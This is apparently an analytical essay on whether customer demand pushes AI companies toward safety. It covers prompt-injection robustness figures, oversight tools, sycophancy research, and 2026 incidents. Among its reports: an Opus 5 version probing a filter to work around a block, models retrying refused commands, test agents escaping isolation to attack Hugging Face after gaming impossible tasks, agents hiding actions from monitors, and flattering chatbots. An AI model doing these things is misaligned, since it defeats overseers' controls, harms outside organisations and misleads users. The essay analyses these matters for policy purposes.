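|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing the web | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor on all three tasks. The coding result may slightly overstate its robustness, because the attacker had practised on older models. The browsing result of 0% comes from 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each. If those scenarios were a random sample of what customers do, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2%.

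Even within one company, more capable models aren't always more robust, so customers can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Without safeguards, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, failed 29.7% of the time in the browsing test, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Some of the improvement comes from safeguards around the model. Anthropic's strongest setting, auto mode, checks incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks actions that look dangerous, so an attacker has to get past both safeguards. Such safeguards don't always help much. Anthropic reported that its old browser safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved version cut it to 1.4%.

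Unlike these filters, a fixed restriction doesn't depend on recognising an attack. For example, a rule could stop Alice's assistant from attaching any file to a reply to an outsider unless she approves it. The rule would hold however persuasive Bob's message was, because the program around the model would enforce it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a more general method from Microsoft that controls how information may flow through an agent so that hidden instructions can't trigger forbidden actions. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend isolating untrusted material from the part of the system that decides what to do.

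Restrictions like this have an alignment tax because they also block things customers want. Suppose Alice approves ten replies with attachments each day, at 30 seconds each. That adds up to 20 hours over 240 working days. If her time costs $50 an hour, the rule costs $1,000 a year, which is cheap protection for a payroll file. But a firm that bought the assistant to answer mail overnight would lose most of what it paid for. The tax therefore depends much more on how independently the customer wants the agent to work than on how strong the restriction is.

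Developers report much more about the attacks their safeguards stop than about the useful work those safeguards prevent. Anthropic's browsing test, for instance, counts successful attacks but not legitimate actions that auto mode blocked. A filter that blocked every action would also score 0%, so it is hard to tell whether that result justifies the useful work lost.

According to OpenAI's card, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to stop and ask the user cut the rate of unintended outcomes in realistic office tasks from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the same policy cut the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Asking for approval therefore adds less protection when a model is already careful, but it still interrupts the user. These tasks tested mistakes under ambiguous instructions, not prompt injection, so approval could help more against a determined attacker.

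Safeguards can also fail in unexpected ways. During Anthropic's internal testing, a filter wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5 from submitting some code. The model ran its own copy of the filter to find what had triggered it, then worked around the problem. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refused command in 5% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by trying something similar, while Astra never did. Restrictions should hold even when the agent doesn't respect them, though they are more effective when it does.

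Providers now sell protection against prompt injection along with the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a filter that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Anthropic also released a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, and published its code so that customers' security staff can inspect it. One would expect this if large buyers refuse to use agents that their own experts can't check.

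### What the gap between providers says about demand

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 contest succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. A much more robust model was already on sale, so Gemini's rate was not the best the technology allowed. The gap also shows that customer demand had not forced every large provider to match the best. Either customers didn't know about the difference, or they cared more about price, speed and ability.

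Buyers' ignorance is a plausible explanation, since they had few independent comparisons and developers disclosed very different amounts. VentureBeat points out that the system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, reported prompt injection tests in only one setting, using attacks OpenAI already knew about. By then, Anthropic was publishing results for several settings, with and without safeguards. A buyer would have had to compare attackers' success rate in one document with defenders' success rate in the other.

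Better information seems to encourage competition. OpenAI's results barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but improved greatly with Astra, released about six weeks after Anthropic published its comparison. In early August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card. The timing fits a response to Anthropic, but OpenAI may have already planned the work, and it had another reason to tighten security after its models attacked Hugging Face in July.

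Google's models seem to have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because contestants had aimed some of the attacks at Gemini 2.5 Pro and none at Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic treats robustness as a selling point, though not always a prominent one. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who found Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection more exciting than its other test scores but said it was "a bit buried in the system card". Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions that model's greater resistance after describing its performance and lower running costs.

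We can't infer from Anthropic's lead how much of this work was due to customer demand. The company might have done some of it for safety even if it had been unprofitable. Sales figures showing that customers left less robust models after the contest results appeared would help, but the contests measured only attacks. So there is stronger evidence that providers can make large improvements than that demand alone produced them.

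The results for Opus 5.5 also suggest that the effect of demand may be narrow. The model matched or beat its predecessor at resisting attacks on its users, but it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, which customers value. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it applies in its products. One kind of safety does not always improve at the expense of the other, since Opus 5 had earlier become both harder to hijack and better at refusing malicious computer tasks. But customers have a direct reason to pay only for resistance to attacks on themselves.

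### How much depended on public institutes

Public institutes played a large part in producing these figures. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored both contests alongside AI companies. In 2025 it and its American counterpart, CAISI, coordinated the judging, with human experts available for appeals against automated decisions. In 2026 the British institute helped design the scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the analysis method. Both institutes received the full set of attacks, while each partner company received those against its own models.

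Much of this testing would probably continue without public money. Providers want to find weaknesses before their customers do, and a private company like Gray Swan can sell them that service. Anthropic uses one of Gray Swan's automated tools for its own testing. The 2026 contest's prizes totaled $40,000, which any large AI company could afford.

Providers are less likely to pay for a fair comparison with their rivals, since a provider that expects to come last has little reason to publish the ranking. In the 2026 contest, participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking, so they couldn't target a company they disliked. CAISI has also tested models whose developers hadn't asked for a public comparison. It found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones, and easier to trick into sending phishing emails or handing over users' passwords.

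## What buyers and users reward in oversight tools and model behaviour

Alice's accountancy firm decides which AI assistant to buy, but Alice is the one who uses it. The firm worries about leaks and may pay for software that monitors the assistant. Alice wants help with her email, and if there is a thumbs-up button, she will press it when she likes an answer. Both influence what the provider sells, and they may want different things.

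### Four kinds of oversight tool

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, sorts oversight products by who would buy them. Businesses and governments that use AI for critical work need monitoring software, which records what a system does and can alert them to unusual activity. A log would show Alice's firm that the payroll file went to Bob at 9:14, so the firm could warn the employees quickly, but it wouldn't bring the file back. The log might also not show whether the assistant had obeyed Bob or made a mistake.

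Filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. Large businesses use them, and so do start-ups that build on another company's model. A filter might block a user's message because it resembles earlier attacks, or block the model's reply because it contains bank details. Filters are less reliable against attacks disguised in new ways, and they can't catch a bad answer that contains nothing forbidden, such as a false assurance that a client's tax return is correct.

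In paid attack testing, specialists try to break a system before criminals do, then give the customer, often a company about to launch a product, a list of weaknesses to fix. Testers can show that a weakness exists, but not that there are no others. Their findings also go out of date when the provider changes the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within a year of its launch there. A firm whose staff used ChatGPT would have had to repeat its tests five times to keep its findings current.

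Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings. They might reveal a hidden aim in a model that behaves well whenever anyone is watching, which the other three kinds of tool would probably miss. But finding no sign of a hidden aim doesn't prove that there isn't one. Alice's firm couldn't use such a tool because it rents its model over the internet and can't look inside it. The main customers are the few companies that develop advanced models, and they can build their own tools.

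Tools that deal with attacks and leaks therefore have the most potential customers, while the tool most relevant to a deceptive model has the fewest.

### Security companies buy in

On 16 September 2025 the cybersecurity company Check Point (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy Lakera, which sells attack testing and filters for AI systems. The companies didn't disclose the price, but CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* reports an estimate of $300 million. The same day, CrowdStrike announced plans to buy Pangea, another AI security company, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera*. Cato Networks, SentinelOne and Tenable had also bought AI security companies.

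These takeovers are good evidence that established security companies expect customers to pay for protection, since the companies are risking their own money. They are weaker evidence that the protection works, because an acquirer may want a start-up's staff or fear that a rival will offer a more complete package.

All five start-ups sell security, so the deals are also weak evidence of demand for other kinds of safety. BlueDot thinks markets are terrible at pricing safety, although one of the article's authors is building a safety company. A reader advised founders of such companies to start with security, because businesses already fear attacks and pay to prevent them.

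Check Point's takeover of Lakera may make Lakera's filter more trustworthy, because Check Point would risk losing customers if the filter failed badly, and it says it protects over 100,000 organisations. But Check Point can also sell the filter as part of a larger package, and customers who buy the package may never compare the filter with its rivals.

### Telling a good filter from a bad one

Check Point claims that Lakera's filter has a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5%. These are the seller's own figures, and the announcement doesn't specify which attacks they cover.

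Suppose a large firm's assistants read 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks. If the filter matched its claimed rates exactly, it would flag 9.8 attacks and about 50 harmless messages, so five out of six alarms would be false. One attack would get through every five days. The filter would probably do worse against attackers who had studied it. Anthropic's old browser filter, for example, made almost no difference to the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

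Customers also notice the filter's false alarms much more than the attacks it misses. Somebody will complain within the hour if it blocks a genuine invoice, but the firm may never find out that it missed a well-hidden attack. A seller that listens to its customers will therefore hear mostly about false alarms. The easiest way to reduce those is to make the filter less strict, which might make customers happier even though it protects them less.

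Information asymmetry can drive the better product off the market. Suppose a strong filter costs $50 per user to supply and is worth $70 to a customer, while a weak one costs $10 and is worth $20. If customers can't tell them apart and half the filters on sale are weak, they will pay at most $45, the average of the two values. That doesn't cover the cost of the strong filter, so its maker leaves the market. Customers then expect a weak filter and will pay no more than $20. Only the weak filter is still sold, although the strong one would have created twice as much value net of cost ($20 per user rather than $10).

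Real buyers can judge a filter to some extent by hiring testers, asking other customers or trying it on attacks they have collected. But each method costs money, and a small accountancy firm is unlikely to do much of this. An independent comparison of filters, like the one Gray Swan and its partners built for models, would help small buyers most.

### What people say they would pay for

Choice experiments can measure what people would pay for a feature without selling it to them. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, gave 1,999 American users of AI assistants six choices, each between two imaginary subscriptions or neither. The subscriptions differed in price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the provider trained its model on them, and in whether answers included sponsored content. The analysis assumes that each feature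 adds to or subtracts from a plan's appeal:

appeal = β₁ × human review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsored answers + β₄ × price + chance

The monthly value of avoiding human review is then β₁/β₄. Removing human review raised the chance that someone would choose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar lowered it by about one point, so Zou estimates that avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month. Zou's other estimates are $6.46 for avoiding sponsored answers and $2.97 for keeping conversations out of training.

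The experiment tested privacy features, so it doesn't show what people would pay for a model that is harder to hijack. But it suggests a conflict between privacy and oversight. People would pay most to avoid human review, which is one way for a provider to check what its model is doing, and the amount rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Users may therefore resist oversight most in the conversations where a bad answer could do the most harm.

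People also say they would pay for things they haven't bought. More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more privacy protections, such as temporary chats or deleting their history. Knowing made about twice as much difference as one extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Buyers probably know even less about a model's resistance to attack, which is far harder to look up than a training policy.

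A choice experiment also gives people information they normally lack. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health*, offered 957 women at a hospital in China's Hebei province a choice of hypothetical health chatbots, and found that they preferred one with 100% accuracy. This is good evidence that people want accurate answers, but real chatbots don't come with a reliable accuracy label, and a confident wrong answer may look as good as a right one.

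For most buyers, trust is the closest substitute for such a label. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT. Claude was one of the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who knew of it and didn't use it. Using Claude may have led people to trust it, or trusting it may have led them to use it. Despite this trust, Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT.

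Greater trust may also not let a provider charge more. In the survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI agent. Each additional unit of trust multiplied the odds that someone would be willing to pay a monthly fee by 1.52. But trust didn't predict how much people would pay. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so a provider that is clearly safer than its rivals might still be able to charge more. If it can't, it would have to recover the cost of its safety work by attracting more customers.

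### Users who prefer flattery

Better information might get buyers to pay for more robust models. Whether it would cure sycophancy is less clear, because many users like being flattered.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

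Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read either a reply that took their side or one that said they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied how friendly the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much the flattering version changed participants' answers, in points on seven-point scales.

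| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rating of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varied author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Flattery made people more confident that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they rated it more highly and were more inclined to return. It may also hurt someone who never used the chatbot. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Like the employees in the payroll file, the friend who doesn't get an apology has no way to influence what the provider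 sells.

The experiments may exaggerate the demand for flattery because they compared a flattering chatbot with an unpleasantly critical one. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Participants might have been just as happy with a neutral adviser as with the flattering one.

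In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. Asked which one they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

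Users may not learn much about a flattering chatbot from experience, though that is how people normally learn about products. In another of the five studies, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or talked to one of the three every other day for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users might well notice that they feel more understood, but they are unlikely to blame the chatbot for their lower satisfaction with their social lives.

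### How much flattery people want

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that demand for flattery has a limit. In the study, 1,500 people made a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more flattering one or decided without help.

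The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. People found a more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want. They also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery.

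The ordinary chatbot also did some good. It moved people away from their initial leaning, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made their answers more accurate where there was a right answer. It apparently gave them enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that it would move people further towards their initial leaning.

These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear to. People seem to prefer moderate flattery to neutrality or criticism, but they don't want unlimited flattery. The subject probably matters too. Someone deciding how to invest wants to make money, so useful information is worth more to them than praise, while someone who has quarrelled with a friend may mainly want to hear that the friend was wrong. Alice's firm has a good reason to pay for an assistant that tells her when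 she has made a mistake in a tax return, but she may use a chatbot at home for quite different reasons.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people's sycophancy ratings of very flattering and less flattering chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. But participants in the Stanford research rated flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can evidently notice that a chatbot agrees with them a great deal and still think its advice is fair.

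Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before models are released. The difficulty is more commercial than technical. The Stanford team found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Adding that instruction would cost a provider almost nothing, but the provider might lose some users to a more agreeable rival.

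### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users more than they would accept. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that it supported outright delusions.

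OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals, each a different way of scoring its answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A small increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make training push a model towards flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.9. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

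OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and let the users' response outweigh the testers' doubts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy, so OpenAI already knew that it didn't want this behaviour.

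Customers couldn't have known about this in advance. OpenAI publishes its safety testing for big launches, but it expected this change to be subtle and didn't announce it beforehand. It later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. A business that had carefully checked ChatGPT in March could have found its staff using a noticeably different product in late April.

Optimists can fairly reply that the market corrected the mistake within days. The episode is one of the clearest examples of reputation making an AI company safer. Users complained publicly, and Willison (2025) mentions in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had contacted him about the story. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, though no law required it to. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat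 problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when users' responses look good.

But the correction depended on people noticing the flattery. Someone who rates a single pleasant reply in a private chat may see nothing wrong with it. The fault is hard to miss when thousands of people compare replies in public and the chatbot was noticeably less flattering the week before. If a model had always flattered people a little, they would have no such change to notice.

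GPT-4o was already flattering people before the update. For the imagined disputes in their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues got the flattering replies from a version released in November 2024, five months before the one that OpenAI withdrew. That version took the user's side without being told to. Participants rated its replies more highly than the critical ones and were more likely to want its advice again.

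## What companies did in 2026 when safety cost them money

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their most advanced work for safety reasons, and Anthropic also dropped a promise to make such delays. These decisions are the best evidence so far of what AI companies do when safety is expensive, but they are hard to interpret. A company that stops a training run might fear losing customers, bad press or a new law, or its leaders and staff might believe that continuing is dangerous.

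Timing is one clue to a company's motive. A company that acts before the public knows about a problem can't be responding to bad press, though it may be anticipating it. Another clue is who benefits, because the desire for sales can explain a precaution that protects customers much more easily than one that protects people who aren't customers.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

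Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also complained of an anti-regulatory political climate, and said that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards future models would need. It cited a RAND report's finding that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

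Anthropic was more direct with journalists. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

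Competition explains why Anthropic gave up the pause, and it does so in the way that models of racing predict. Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but they don't explain giving up the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could pause until it finds out. The revision is therefore strong evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, especially because the evidence comes from the company's own account.

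The old policy had worked while following it cost fairly little. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first version. In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to introduce filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, at what the company calls a reasonable cost. Few customers would have asked for such filters, so sales don't explain them well.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published, nonbinding safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many observers now expected some effort from the company, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

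The risk reports have already embarrassed Anthropic at least once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap in the filters, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Customers could not have discovered the gap themselves, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have been tempted to keep quiet unless it expected a leak.

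### Anthropic's precautions in the spring

Anthropic took some expensive precautions months before its most serious incidents became public. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the practice tasks the company uses in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Some tasks were impossible to solve honestly, and others let the model earn the reward by cheating. In February the company threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of this. In April it stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty.

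Starting in early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. These moves began before the July incidents, so they could not have been a response to them. However, Anthropic described the moves in a post about those incidents, when it had good reason to look careful.

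The optimists can claim much of this as a success for market incentives. Anthropic had commercial reasons to act before any customer complained or any law required it, since a coding model that learns to fake its results is a bad product, and thieves who stole the company's best model would take its most valuable asset. But the effort was incomplete, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, and the security work largely overlooked tests that other organisations ran on Anthropic's models.

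### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack into software. It had meant to keep the AI agents off the internet and, in these tests, isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, investigated with Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents got around these restrictions and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

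Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

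OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The failure to stop the agents may have come from poor communication rather than a decision to put speed first.

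The incident had no effect on OpenAI's customer data or products, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Customers therefore had no reason to complain or stop buying. OpenAI also ran the test without protections that it used in its products. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

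Removing some of these protections was legitimate, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. That doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so it wasn't concerned only with customers, but it hadn't extended the monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

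### How the incidents came to light

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. This was quick, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack by then, and silence would have been risky.

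This disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, which customer demand had not done. Anthropic began the review two days later and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The office of Rep. Casar points out in a letter that the earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. It adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply to Congress suggests that the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. A company can't respond to an incentive to fix a fault it doesn't know about, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

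OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood investigate at its offices for six days. It chose the dates they could examine, excluded its own response from the investigation, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR stands by its conclusions but says that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

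In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the investigators were able to publish some very unflattering findings, so the report was clearly more than advertising. But a voluntary investigation depends on the company's goodwill, which is least reliable when the findings would be most damaging. A reader who commented on the report on LessWrong wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if companies refused.

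### What the companies stopped

The table shows the main interruptions to training that the two companies announced after the attack.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk practice tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Three break-ins during tests, and another incident in a British government test |
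| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A research model's escape to the internet |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Anthropic also halted external hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly halted internal ones, while it improved monitoring and isolation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause.

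In August OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security measures came at "great cost". It doesn't give a total, but it says that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. If a set of tests uses $1 million of computing power, monitoring it adds about $200,000. Customers get little in return for this alignment tax when the tests involve a model they will never use.

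But OpenAI protected its near-term sales. In a post quoted by traeai, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company still expected to release great new models soon and that the pause would affect "further-out releases". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the following month. The August pause therefore shows that OpenAI would delay future products, but not that it would give up current revenue.

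The September pause was broader, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its test systems, and they found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI would have had little reason to search so hard for embarrassing faults if the pause had been only for show.

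Outsiders still couldn't confirm that OpenAI had fixed everything. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but that neither group had verified this. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

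In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Giving up a product it had been about to sell is more impressive than pausing research, but it is also the decision that customer demand explains best. An accountancy firm wouldn't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, and a release followed by a hasty withdrawal could have cost OpenAI more than a delay.

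Customer demand is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's delay in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company needed more time to improve the next model's security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security from work on its models' abilities, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

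### Companies that ask for rules

In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for one immediately.

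On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for more oversight of AI companies, and Altman agreed within hours. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). The result was a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, in which companies promised to police themselves. Two months later there were still no new federal laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article.

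Amodei and OpenAI's leaders again proposed rules for AI companies on 30 November. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the companies, and to let the government block dangerous training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. Companies could raise these limits by proving that their safeguards work. Altman and Brockman were much vaguer than Amodei about what the government would do to a company that broke the rules.

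A company can want such rules for selfish reasons and still be right that they are needed. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a company $500 million if its rivals carried on, but only $50 million if they delayed too. If the company planned to delay anyway, a law requiring its rivals to do the same would save it $450 million. OpenAI made a similar point when it asked for common standards that would stop careful companies from losing out to faster ones. The companies may not be able to arrange this privately, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

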